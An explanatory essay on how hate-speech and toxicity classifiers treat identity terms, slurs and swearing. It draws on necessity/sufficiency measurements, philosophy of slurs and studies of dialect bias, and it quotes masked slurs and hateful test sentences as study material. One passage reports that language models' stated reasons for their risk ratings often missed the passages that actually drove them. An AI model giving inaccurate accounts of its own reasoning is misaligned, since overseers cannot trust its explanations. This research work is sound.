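Joshi and colleagues' formulas use the correct label, so they describe how a classifier should treat a word. The same formulas describe how the classifier does treat the word if the label it assigns replaces the correct one. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) used them this way in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, on six classifiers built from BERT, a language model that was then standard for the purpose. They trained the classifiers on three collections of online posts, once with labels for hate speech and once with labels for abuse in general, which need not target a protected group.

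They took their test sentences from HateCheck, a set of short handwritten examples with a slot for the name of a group. They used the openly hateful ones about women and about Muslims, such as "[group] are scum", that a classifier correctly flagged. To estimate how necessary "Muslims" was in a sentence, they blanked out the word, sometimes along with others, had a language model fill the gap, and recorded how often the classifier's prediction changed. To estimate how sufficient it was, they kept "Muslims", replaced other words, and recorded how often the prediction stayed the same. They made about 100 such rewrites for each word.

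The model that filled the gaps was trained only on harmless posts. Otherwise, it might have filled the gaps around "Muslims" with new abuse, as much online text does. The classifier would then have been right to flag the rewritten sentence, but "Muslims" would have looked sufficient even though the new abuse caused the flag.

Balkır and colleagues also ran the classifiers on 90 neutral or positive HateCheck sentences, such as "I live with two Muslims" and "I love women". And they compared their measures with SHAP and LIME, two popular methods of explaining a classifier's verdict. Both give each word a single score for its importance. These are some of the results, with each classifier listed by the collection and the labels used to train it:

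| Classifier | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless mentions flagged | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate speech | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% | 0.36 | 0.018 |
| Founta, hate speech | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% | 0.84 | 0.013 |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% | 0.39 | 0.042 |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% | 0.37 | −0.032 |

The words "women" and "Muslims" were about equally necessary for the Founta hate speech classifier to recognise hate, since replacing either word usually changed its classification. But "Muslims" was also nearly enough by itself for the classifier to flag a sentence, and "women" was not, so it flagged 35 of the 45 harmless sentences about Muslims and only one of the 45 about women. Measuring necessity alone would have missed this difference.

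LIME did not detect the difference and gave "women" a slightly higher score. SHAP detected it in this classifier but failed on the two abuse classifiers. It gave "Muslims" almost identical scores in both, 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78% of harmless mentions of Muslims and the other 22%. In the Founta abuse classifier, "Muslims" was important mainly because the verdict stayed the same when other words changed (sufficiency). In the Davidson classifier, it was important mainly because the verdict changed without it (necessity). A single score combines the two, but only sufficiency produces false positives on harmless mentions.

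Across the six classifiers and two words, sufficiency has a correlation of about 0.95 with the share of harmless mentions that a classifier flags, computed over twelve pairs of figures. That is impressive given that Balkır and colleagues measured sufficiency only on hateful sentences. The evidence is still narrow because it covers only two groups, only English, and only short template sentences that are much tidier than real comments.

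Necessity affected how often a classifier flagged abuse that wasn't aimed at protected groups. The classifier that relied most on identity terms (necessity of 0.96 for "women" and 0.97 for "Muslims") flagged none of the abuse aimed at objects or individuals, and 2% of the abuse aimed at unprotected groups such as artists. The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest necessity for the two words taken together, flagged 37% of the sentences that abused objects, including remarks like "I really can't stand cauliflower", which is not abuse under any reasonable policy. But the first classifier also flagged 36% of harmless mentions of women and 82% of harmless mentions of Muslims. It had correctly learned that hate speech must target a protected group, but it often treated the mention of one as enough to make a comment hateful.

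In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) call this mistake "false global sufficiency". They prefer the term to "spurious correlation", which suggests the clue is irrelevant. For example, describing a protected group in very negative words is a strong sign of abuse, but such descriptions also occur in sentences like "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting". They gave three classifiers equal numbers of hateful descriptions and objections to such descriptions, averaged each classifier's accuracy over all possible thresholds, and subtracted the result from 1. A classifier that could not tell the two apart at all would score 0.50. The three scored 0.40, 0.41 and 0.50.

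### What the values ought to be

Since necessity and sufficiency can describe how a classifier ought to behave, it is possible to write down the values that each kind of word should have. They depend on the label. In a survey for *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025), researchers told participants that hate speech expresses hatred towards people because of attributes such as race or religion, while offensive language contains offensive terms but targets no group in particular. General toxicity covers both. On those definitions, the desired values look roughly like this:

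| | Necessity for hate speech | Sufficiency for hate speech | Necessity for general toxicity | Sufficiency for general toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity term | High where it alone names the target | Low | Medium: "I hate you" is toxic too | Low |
| Slur | High where it carries the insult, low beside an open threat | Disputed | High where it carries the insult, low beside an open threat | Disputed |
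| Swear word | Low | Low | High where nothing else is rude, otherwise low | Disputed |

Several entries follow from the definitions and don't depend on what anyone thinks of swearing. Hate speech needs a target with a protected characteristic, so if only one word in a comment names the target, that word is necessary. A swear word names no group, so it can't be sufficient for hate speech. It isn't necessary either, because a hateful sentence stays hateful when "f\*cking" is removed.

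Whether a slur is necessary to make a comment toxic depends mostly on the sentence. Replacing the slur in "you are a [slur]" with the group's ordinary name usually removes the insult, but the same replacement in a call to kill every member of the group leaves the call just as hateful. People can generally agree on such cases even if they disagree about slurs.

Whether a slur should be enough to make a comment toxic depends on the forum's standard. If the standard is that nobody should have to read a certain slur there, the word should have a sufficiency of 1 for toxicity, and a classifier that blocks a victim's report of being called it is doing what the forum wants. If the standard allows such reports, or reclaimed uses, the sufficiency has to be lower. Experiments can show that a model in effect applies one of these standards, though they can't settle which one a forum should adopt. For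 example, *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) found that WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs in the paper's test. A designer can also use a slur as a reason to check a comment, without making it enough to flag the comment. In the system that *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes, when a comment contains a word from a list of offensive terms, a language model checks how the writer used it.

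The same choice arises for swearing under a general toxicity label. "F\*ck" is almost enough to make a comment toxic if "toxic" means rude, but not if it means likely to drive people out of a forum whose members swear at each other as friends. Jigsaw's definition includes both rudeness and driving people away, so it doesn't settle whether the word alone is enough.

Even the identity term's row contains value judgements. Its low sufficiency is correct only if people can mention a group without being disrespectful, which a forum owner who objects to any mention of homosexuality would deny. Its high necessity for hate speech depends on which groups count as protected. "Immigrants are scum" is hate speech if immigration status is protected, and merely abusive if it isn't. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) gives similar cases using the sentence "They are terrible".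 According to the paper, the sentence is toxic when it refers to immigrants but not when it refers to computers, and when it refers to singers, the answer depends on the definition of toxicity that the developers have chosen.

Under the usual definition, no identity term or swear word should be enough on its own to make a comment hate speech. A slur might be enough, but only under a standard that someone has to justify.

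### Language models

It is only partly known whether newer systems come closer to these values. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) examined commercial moderation services and found "gay", "jews", "disabled" and other identity words among those that contributed most to false positives. The study used SHAP, but on harmless texts that the services had flagged. A word's importance in these texts is a better guide to whether the word alone is enough to get a comment flagged than its importance in hateful texts, because a harmless text contains nothing that justifies flagging it.

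In September 2026, Wang and Song ran four large language models on HateCheck (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*). The models did much better than the BERT classifiers had on harmless mentions of groups. GLM-5.3-Flash, one of the four, flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Of the 13 statements about Black people that it wrongly flagged, 8 involved reclaimed slurs. HateCheck's sentences have been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them in training, but an identity term alone no longer appears to be anywhere near enough for a model to flag a comment.

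The remaining errors have more to do with necessity, although Wang and Song did not calculate it. Of the 26 sentences that all four models got wrong, 24 abused individuals or unprotected targets, as in "You are human garbage". HateCheck doesn't count these as hate speech because they attack no protected group. The models flagged them anyway, so they did not treat an attack on a protected group as necessary for hate speech. These errors may reflect a different definition of hate speech more than a misreading of the sentences, since many people would call such abuse hateful.

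Two of the models also made the opposite mistake with "women". Hy4 Preview, for example, recognised "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hate speech but attributed "I really can't stand women like you" to personal dislike. Here the model did require an attack on a protected group, but failed to find one in the sentence about women. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition to the instructions. Although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, the gap did not shrink by a statistically significant amount. Hy4 also missed 13 hateful statements about immigrants that it had caught before, because the definition does not list immigration status. Whoever wrote the list had changed the desired value for "immigrants", perhaps without meaning to, and Hy4's answers changed accordingly.

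Researchers have also begun to calculate the two probabilities directly for language models. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies them to the steps of a model's written reasoning to find which steps are unnecessary. The application closest to moderation is *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), which had eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models rate the risk of 100 artificial prompts from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages, such as profanity, a request for illegal advice or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The study tested how necessary a passage was for the rating by deleting it, and how sufficient it was by deleting only the other risky passages.

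The models also had to name the three features that influenced them most. Their rankings agreed only moderately with the measurements, with average correlations of 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. They cited jailbreak attempts most often, though harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating. In about a quarter of the answers, a feature the model left out was more necessary than one it named.

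Some platforms now get a written reason with each verdict. If a language model removes a post and explains that it contains a slur, that may be true even if the slur isn't why the model removed the post. To test whether the slur was necessary for the verdict, a moderator has to replace it and submit the post again, and to test whether it was sufficient, the moderator has to keep the slur and change everything else.

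## Is a slur offensive in itself or only in some uses?

Someone who posts "A man on the bus shouted '[slur]' at me" has written a slur without insulting anybody. A classifier's decision to flag the post may be correct if slurs are offensive in themselves, but it is wrong if they are offensive only when speakers use them to demean people.

Philosophers of language wrote little about slurs before this century. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, attribute this to a shared assumption that slurs offend because of what they mean. Most philosophers still hold some version of that view, though they disagree about what the offensive meaning is. A minority, including Stojnić and Lepore, thinks slurs have no such meaning.

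### What a theory of slurs has to explain

With most words, a speaker who denies a claim or asks about it does not make that claim. Someone who says "Baldwin is not a Ukrainian" or "Is Baldwin a Ukrainian?" has not called Baldwin a Ukrainian. But if the speaker replaces "Ukrainian" with the N-word, both sentences are offensive. *Inflammatory Content* (Hom, 2025) lists the same effect in reports of what other people believe and in dialogue from novels. Philosophers call this projection, because the offence seems to extend beyond the part of the sentence that should contain it.

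A slur can offend even when it is quoted, although quoting a word normally lets people discuss it without expressing what it means. A teacher who explains what "ouch" means, for example, is not expressing pain. Stojnić and Lepore avoid real slurs in their examples and use "mudblood", an insult in the Harry Potter books for wizards whose parents are not wizards. "'Mudblood' has 8 letters" is a remark about spelling, but the same remark about a real slur can upset people, and academic papers on slurs often open with an apology for mentioning them. An unrelated word that sounds like a slur can also offend. In 2020, a professor at the University of Southern California told a class about a Mandarin filler word, the equivalent of "um", that sounds like the N-word. Some students were outraged even though the professor had said in advance which word of which language was coming.

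Slurs also differ in how offensive they are, even when they target the same group. Competent speakers argue about which of two slurs is worse, and neither side seems to have misunderstood the words. Members of a targeted group can sometimes turn a slur into a friendly word, which would be strange if the word were offensive no matter who said it.

"Offensive" can mean either derogatory or causing offence. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, separates derogating people, which is something a speaker does, from offending them, which depends on how they react. In Jeshion's example, two homophobic friends are alone with a man they believe to be gay, and one of them calls him a slur. The man barely understands English, has never heard the word, and will never meet anyone who associates anything with it. The speaker has derogated him even though nobody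 is offended or ever will be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* makes a similar point about a Ku Klux Klan rally, where the N-word derogates Black people even if none of them is there to hear it. The Mandarin lesson was the reverse case, since it offended students without derogating anyone.

### Offence that comes from meaning

The most direct explanation is that a slur makes a degrading claim. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, sets out the formula that Hom proposed in 2008. Calling someone by a slur for group N means that the person

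ought to be subject to *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ because of being *d*₁ + … + *d*ₙ, all because of being N.

Each *p* is a kind of mistreatment, such as exclusion from management jobs, and each *d* is a trait from the group's stereotype, such as deviousness. Racist institutions and practices determine what is on the two lists. Speakers don't need to know the lists to use the word, just as they can talk about water without knowing any chemistry. In 2013, Hom and May gave a shorter version, in which the slur means that a person deserves a negative moral judgement for belonging to the group.

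Nobody deserves contempt for belonging to a group, so on Hom and May's view a slur is true of no one, and a person who protests "I am not a [slur]" is right. Hom counts this as a large advantage of the view, because if a slur and the group's neutral name picked out the same people, "All African Americans are [slur]s" would be as certainly true as "All African Americans are African American", and the racist would know a fact that everyone else denies.

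Hom argues that "Hermione is not a mudblood" can still offend, even if the slur makes a degrading claim and the sentence denies it. To understand the sentence, hearers have to sort people into the racist category, which is disturbing for anyone who rejects that category. Speakers who use the category, even to deny that someone belongs to it, also suggest that they find it sensible.

This is plausible for denials and questions, but less so for a remark about spelling, which doesn't classify anyone. For such cases, Hom adds that hearers may suspect the speaker's motives. Some people enjoy saying forbidden words under cover of a quotation or song lyric, which Hom calls linguistic ventriloquism, and hearers can't easily rule this out where bigotry is common. If Hom is right, a quotation offends largely because hearers doubt the motives of the person quoting, so it should offend less when that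 person has an obvious good reason.

On Jeshion's 2013 theory, a slur refers to the same people as the neutral name, but the speaker also expresses contempt for them because they belong to the group, and presents belonging to it as what they fundamentally are. On this view, a slur works like the neutral name spoken in a contemptuous tone or with "goddamn" in front of it. It adds nothing to what the sentence claims, so denying the claim leaves the contempt in place.

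Stojnić and Lepore object that bigots often use slurs casually, without feeling anything at the time. A speaker can call someone a slur for gay men and add "I love them, they are wonderful people!" This is odd, but Stojnić and Lepore don't think it is incoherent, as it would be after "goddamn homosexual." Jeshion replies that contempt is a way of regarding people. It requires neither a surge of emotion nor a belief that the group is despicable, so speakers can sincerely deny the belief and still hold the group in contempt. That seems true of many casual bigots, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a speaker's denials become weak evidence against it.

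Camp (2013), in *Slurring Perspectives*, argues that slurs present people from a perspective that hearers without prejudice most want to resist but find hard to dislodge. A perspective in Camp's sense is a way of noticing, explaining and responding to things, so a speaker can't deny it claim by claim. In *Slurs as Dual-Act Expressions* (2018), Camp describes a speaker who uses a slur as both saying that someone belongs to a group and endorsing a derogating perspective on that group. "Jake is not a [slur]" denies only that Jake belongs to the group. Unlike some rivals, Camp doesn't think the offence always survives reporting or embedding, which in some clear cases does protect the speaker.

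Stojnić and Lepore object that a slur brings to mind much more than a perspective, including facts about who coined it and who had power over whom. Camp could widen the perspective to include all of this. But then two people who disagreed about how bad a slur is would have to disagree about what it means, when such people usually agree on its meaning.

### Offence without an offensive meaning

In 2013, Anderson and Lepore proposed that slurs are simply forbidden words. A slur means the same as the neutral name, and it offends because saying it breaks a taboo. This is the easiest explanation of why quoting a slur offends, since a ban on saying a word can cover quoting it. But it can't explain how the two homophobic friends demeaned the man who didn't understand them, because even if they broke a taboo, that isn't what demeaned him. A taboo also needs a reason, and the obvious reason for this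 one is that people use slurs to demean others. *Slurs, synonymy, and taboo* (2022) acknowledges that the theory has had little support and offers a modified version in which the taboo is part of the word's conventional meaning.

In *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, Bolinger (2015) compares slurs to rude behaviour. A speaker who chooses the slur when they could have used the neutral name shows a preference for it, and hearers are entitled to take that as an endorsement of the word and its associations. Nunberg (2018) gives a related account, in which the choice signals which group of speakers someone sides with. This focus on choice explains the question about Baldwin well, because the speaker could have asked it politely.

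Stojnić and Lepore reply that speakers can normally cancel what their choice of words suggests. Someone who says that some of the guests left can add that all of them did. But adding "I have nothing but respect for them" doesn't stop a slur from offending. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the speaker has still chosen to use the slur. Similarly, apologising for being rude doesn't usually convince anyone if the speaker goes on being rude.

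Stojnić and Lepore now attribute a slur's offensiveness to its sound and spelling, which a history of abuse has linked to an open-ended cluster of bad associations. Lepore used to attribute it to the taboo on the word. The new view explains why the Mandarin filler word that sounds like a slur offends nobody when written in Chinese characters, and why asterisks soften a slur even when every reader knows the word. Some Chinese names for other peoples were insulting only when written with a character that contained the sign for "beast", although every version sounded the same.

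Jeshion answers that outrage over sound-alikes is exceptionally rare for any slur except the N-word, so it is a poor basis for a general theory. Hom points out that racists have used "Monday" as a code for the N-word, although the two words share neither sound nor spelling. In *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, Antony (2025) argues that the sounds offend because listeners recognise them as a particular word.

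Some of these theories conflict less than their defenders suggest, because they explain different things. Contempt explains how a speaker can derogate someone who takes no offence, but not why a remark about a slur's spelling upsets people. Taboos and associations explain why people get upset, but not how the speaker derogates anyone. Jeshion therefore holds that a slur expresses contempt and can also offend by bringing stereotypes to mind, recalling a history of oppression or breaking a taboo. This seems more believable than any single cause, although a theory with several causes is also harder to refute.

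### How a slur becomes a friendly word

The targets of a slur can use it warmly, which should be impossible if its meaning is contemptuous. Many philosophers conclude that the word has acquired a second meaning. Jeshion's main example is "queer". Gay activists began to reclaim it in the late 1980s, and in many Western places people now use it more often as a neutral name than as an insult.

Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation, and *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) adopts the distinction for research on moderation. In pride reclamation, people use the word to express dignity and honour in belonging to the group, as in the activist chant "We're here! We're queer!" In insular reclamation, they use it to express camaraderie among themselves, as some Black speakers do with the N-word. The two can lead to different rules about who may say the word. Universities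 now have departments of Queer Studies, a name anyone can use, but outsiders still mostly may not use the N-word in its friendly sense.

That restriction is a problem for the idea of a second meaning. "Bank" has two meanings and anyone can use either, so why can't a white speaker choose the friendly meaning of the N-word? Ritchie's solution is to put the word "we" into the reclaimed meaning. Suppose a woman says, "I'm going out with my b\*tches tonight." On one version of Ritchie's account, the sentence has two possible readings:

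- I'm going out with my women tonight, and they are despicable for being women.
- I'm going out with my women tonight, and we women are laudable for being women.

Only a woman can truthfully say "we women", so a man who tries to use the slur in its friendly sense fails, and hearers are likely to take it as hostile. Ritchie chooses "we" over "I" because a woman can use the slur warmly about women while thinking little of herself. A woman can also still use the slur with contempt.

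Ritchie's account fits the facts well, perhaps because it builds the restriction into the word's meaning. It needs an addition to cover close friends of the group, since members occasionally accept the word from an outsider. Ritchie suggests either that such outsiders count as members during the conversation, or that their friends in the group know what they meant and overlook the literal meaning.

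Bianchi (2014) explains a group's own use of a slur as irony rather than as a second meaning of the word. When members call each other by the slur, they echo the bigots who use it and make clear that they reject the bigots' attitude, much as people caught in a downpour might repeat the forecaster's "lovely day". Stojnić and Lepore object that neither irony nor a second meaning explains why outsiders who use the slur can hardly ever make a friendly intention clear, however favourable the setting.

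Hom attributes the difference between Black and white speakers' use of the N-word to what hearers find likely. It makes little sense for people to insult themselves, so when a Black speaker calls a friend the N-word, hearers look for another explanation, such as protest or solidarity. When a white speaker does the same, bigotry is a likely explanation. This would make the barrier to using the word a matter of degree, and Hom has heard that some Latino speakers, who often face similar bigotry, use the reclaimed word among Black friends without trouble.

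In *Slur Reclamation*, Jusińska (2021) uses the histories of "queer" and the N-word to argue that reclaimed slurs gain a second meaning, and that echoing helps explain how. This seems right for "queer", since students who enrol in Queer Studies don't take the department's name as ironic.

Philosophers also disagree about whether joking is enough to reclaim a word. Bianchi thinks friends can reclaim a word without any political purpose. Ritchie replies that friends have long called each other "a\*\*hole" in jest, yet the word has not gained a positive meaning. Unlike a general insult, a slur has a history of oppression that its targets can subvert. If Ritchie is right, friendly swearing is not reclamation, because the swear word keeps its rude meaning even though the friends don't mind it.

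Reclaiming a slur seems to have an effect. Ritchie cites a 2013 study by Galinsky and colleagues in which people who labelled themselves with a slur felt more powerful, and observers came to see the slur as less negative. But Antony notes that reclaimed slurs can still offend.

### Three posts with the same slur

These philosophers were not writing about classifiers, so what their theories imply for one is a matter of inference. Suppose that three posts contain the same slur for gay men:

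- Quoted: "A man on the bus shouted '[slur]' at me."
- Reclaimed: "Dinner with my favourite [slur]s tonight."
- Hostile: "The new teacher is a [slur]."

| Where the offence comes from | Quoted | Reclaimed | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading claim | The writer makes no such claim, but may offend if the quotation looks like a pretext | A protest if the writer belongs to the group, otherwise probably an insult | Degrading |
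| Expressed contempt | No contempt from the writer, but other causes of offence remain | Depends on which meaning the writer intends | Contemptuous |
| Endorsed perspective | The writer doesn't endorse it | Depends on whether the writer endorses it | Endorsed |
| Taboo | Breaks the taboo, if it covers quotation | Breaks the taboo, unless members of the group are exempt | Breaks the taboo |
| Choice of the slur over a neutral name | The attacker made that choice, though the writer chose to repeat the word | Depends on what the choice signals | Signals endorsement |
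| Sound and spelling | Stings | Stings for some readers | Stings |

The hostile post is the easy case because every theory gives a reason to flag it. The slur is its only hostile word, so a classifier that had learned to ignore the slur would miss the post. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the slur is necessary here, and some association between the word and toxicity is desirable on any of these theories.

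Flagging the quoted post is most clearly right if the word itself is taboo and the taboo makes no exception for quotations. The case for flagging is weaker if the sting lies in the word's sound and spelling. Stojnić and Lepore say that a quoted slur still stings, but they treat whether the quotation was gratuitous or apt as a separate question. On Bolinger's view, too, the passenger is open to some criticism, because "a homophobic slur" would have been enough. Ritchie reports Bolinger's suggestion that people who spell slurs out may reveal a milder fault, such as insensitivity or pleasure in shocking others. But someone who spells out a slur when describing an attack more likely wants readers to know exactly what the man said.

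The right score for the quoted post also depends on what the classifier is meant to measure. Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment makes readers leave, so it is closer to offence, while hate speech is an attack on people, so it is closer to derogation. A quoted slur might therefore deserve a somewhat higher toxicity score on a forum where the word itself drives readers away, but not a higher hate speech score. Two bigots exchanging slurs in a private chat are the opposite case, because they derogate people but neither is likely to leave. A slur alone wouldn't make a post hate speech on any of these theories, since the passenger's post contains one and attacks nobody.

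In the quoted post, the quotation marks and the words "shouted" and "at me" give a classifier the evidence it needs. The reclaimed post contains much less evidence. A gay man might write it about his friends, and a straight man might write the same words to mock his colleagues. If Ritchie's account applies to this slur, the gay man's post is friendly and the straight man's is not, so they deserve different scores. A model that receives only the text, as Perspective does, has to give both the same score. With more training data, it could learn how often posts like this are friendly, but it still couldn't distinguish these two.

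Knowing who wrote the post would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the slur is offensive there. Gay men can use the slur with contempt, and some outsiders have their friends' permission to use it. A platform would also have to ask users about their sexual orientation, which many would reasonably refuse to disclose. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues found that even readers from the targeted group often disagree about such posts when the writer's identity and intent are unclear. The writer's identity matters less for a word like "queer", which anyone can use neutrally, so a classifier that applied one rule to all reclaimed slurs would be wrong about some of them.

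## How often do classifiers flag slurs that are not used to insult?

If nearly every post that contains a slur is abusive, a classifier that treats the slur as toxic will nearly always be right. An early result from Zhou and colleagues seems to confirm this. They trained RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, on the Twitter collection in which they had measured their three classes of words, then tried it on 553 test tweets that contained slurs or other possibly offensive names for groups. It reached an F1 score of 98.8% out of a possible 100%. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are toxic with the share of toxic tweets that the model flags.

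The same model also flagged 85.7% of the tweets in this set that raters had labelled inoffensive.

Both figures can be true because there were hardly any inoffensive tweets to get wrong. The percentages that Zhou and colleagues report for this model and its variants fit only one count: 14 inoffensive tweets, of which the model flagged 12, and 539 toxic ones. With TP for toxic tweets flagged, FP for inoffensive tweets flagged and FN for toxic tweets missed, the formula is

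F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The model wrongly flagged 12 of the 14 non-toxic tweets, but this barely lowers its score because the other 539 tweets are toxic. A program that flagged all 553 without reading them would score 98.7%, so the model's 98.8% is no evidence that it could tell one use of a slur from another. With only 14 non-toxic tweets, the result is compatible with a true false positive rate anywhere between about 57% and 98%.

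The other two classes of words had more inoffensive tweets to test. The counts below are also calculated from the published percentages, and the number flagged is an average over three training runs.

| Words in the tweet | Test tweets | F1 | Labelled inoffensive | Of those, flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slurs and other possibly offensive names for groups | 553 | 98.8% | 14 | 12 | 85.7% |
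| Swear words | 3,236 | 97.3% | 205 | 133 | 64.7% |
| Identity terms | 602 | 89.8% | 293 | 30 | 10.2% |

Slurs had the highest false positive rate, and identity terms had by far the lowest. This doesn't fit the usual view of bias, in which researchers worry most about identity terms and people assume the classifier is right to flag slurs. Measured by F1, the order is reversed, with the classifier doing best on slurs and worst on identity terms. Swearing caused the most false positives in absolute numbers, about eleven times as many as slurs.

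Zhou and colleagues found many labeling errors in the test set, including a toxic label on a tweet whose writer used a mild swear word in wishing to be less annoying. Since the raters saw only the text, some of the 539 "toxic" tweets were probably friendly, and the model's flags on them were counted as correct.

### Other things people do with slurs

To find out how classifiers treat harmless uses, researchers need a collection with more than 14 of them. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020), in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, built one from Reddit comments containing the N-word, a slur for gay men (the f-slur) or a slur for transgender people (the t-slur). They deliberately searched forums that support the targeted groups as well as hostile and general ones. Twenty annotators, working in pairs with backgrounds as different as possible,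 sorted 39,811 comments:

| Use | Example | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | "he's an ugly [f-slur] with greasy hair" | 20,531 (52%) |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed: quotation, recollection, discussion, sarcasm, counter-speech (objecting to someone's hate) | "[t-slur] is a slur please don't use it" | 16,729 (42%) |
| Homonym: the same word with an unrelated meaning | A "[t-slur] tattoo", meaning a tattoo of a car's transmission | 1,998 (5%) |
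| Reclaimed | "get in [t-slur] Formation everyone" | 553 (1%) |

Nearly half of the comments were not derogatory. The derogatory share was only 38% for the N-word, compared with about 59% for each of the other two slurs. These shares don't represent slur use on Reddit as a whole, because Kurrek and colleagues deliberately sought variety. They do show that the 98% found on Twitter doesn't hold everywhere. Many of the comments in hostile forums were derogatory, compared with few in supportive forums and roughly half in general forums, such as those for videos or politics.

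Annotators disagreed most often about reclaimed uses. The two annotators in a pair had disagreed about 68% of the comments finally labelled reclaimed, but only about 9% of those finally labelled derogatory. Kurrek and colleagues also rechecked 100 comments labelled derogatory from a forum where trans people parody discussions of trans topics. After reading the writers' histories and the full threads, they disagreed with 44 of the labels. If that is at all typical of such forums, labels based on the text alone overstate how often slurs are hostile, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to treat too many slurs as hostile.

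Kurrek and colleagues then ran 100 random comments from each category through Perspective. Reclaimed uses and the mixed second category scored about as high as derogatory ones. A comment recalling a stranger shouting slurs at the writer scored 0.889. Another, which told someone that the t-slur is a slur, scored 0.953. It also called that person "ignorant as hell", so some of that score was arguably justified under Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

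HateCheck, the set of handwritten test sentences on which Balkır and colleagues ran their BERT classifiers, avoids such mixed cases. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020), in *HateCheck*, kept only sentences that at least four of five annotators labelled as intended. Three of its tests concern slurs: 144 hateful uses ("You are just a [slur] to me"), 81 reclaimed uses and 30 homonyms, such as "I had this queer feeling we were being watched". Röttger and colleagues tried two BERT models, Perspective's score for identity attacks (with a cutoff of 0.5) and a commercial product called SiftNinja:

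| System | Hateful uses flagged | Reclaimed uses flagged | Homonyms flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the Davidson tweets | 60.4% | 60.5% | 33.3% |
| BERT, trained on the Founta tweets | 41.0% | 66.7% | 30.0% |
| Perspective | 66.0% | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| SiftNinja | 50.0% | 81.5% | 66.7% |

All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as hateful ones. The two tests use different slurs, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers flag a given slur more often when it is reclaimed. The results for individual words look a lot like those of a keyword list. Perspective flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of "n\*gga", "f\*g" and "f\*ggot", but only 7 of the 30 reclaimed uses of "queer" and "b\*tch".

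The classifiers could distinguish between uses of other words. Perspective flagged only 2 of 100 harmless sentences containing profanity and all 140 hateful ones, so it wasn't simply reacting to strong language. This task is easier than judging whether a swear word is rude, because Perspective's identity attack score is meant to detect hate and swear words don't refer to a group.

How a classifier treated a slur depended heavily on its training labels. The two BERT models had the same design, but one flagged 2 of the 19 reclaimed uses of "n\*gga" as hateful and the other flagged all 19. The model that flagged fewer was trained on tweets whose raters could choose "offensive" as a separate category from "hate speech", and Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as not hateful.

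### Black and queer speakers

If classifiers flag reclaimed slurs, they mainly harm the people who reclaim them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured how often classifiers wrongly flag tweets in African American English, a variety of English common among Black Americans. They trained one classifier on each of the two Twitter collections just mentioned, and used software to guess each tweet's dialect from its words. The first classifier wrongly called 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second classifier, the rates of wrongly calling tweets abusive were 26.0% and 4.5%.

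Slurs account for only part of the gap, so a classifier that handled them correctly would still penalise the dialect. In the second collection, "n\*gga" and its plural were the strongest signs of the label "hateful". When Sap and colleagues excluded tweets with those words, the dialect's correlation with that label fell from 0.14 to 0.05, but its correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38. Perspective had a similar problem with sentences that contain no slur. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of African American English understand the first as inoffensive.

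Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, compared how classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets treated the two varieties of English, and found systematic racial bias in all five. Zhou and colleagues' stronger model also flagged more tweets by African American users (12.6% of those in a sample) than by white users (7.2%). Nobody had labelled that sample for toxicity, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The false positive rates from Sap and colleagues don't need this assumption, but they do depend on the raters, who seem to have contributed to the bias. When Sap and colleagues told raters in a separate experiment which dialect a tweet was probably in, the average rating of whether it could offend anyone dropped from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

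Queer speakers face the same problem when they use friendly insults. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on research into "mock impoliteness", a way of talking that helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. A classifier that treats this rudeness as real hostility can silence the people it should protect. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which the toxicity algorithm behind the New York Times comment section rated tweets by contestants on *RuPaul's Drag Race*, a television contest for drag queens, as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists. A site that relied on such scores would have blocked the drag queens first, but the comparison alone doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, since white nationalists can be polite and Jigsaw's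 definition of toxicity includes rudeness.

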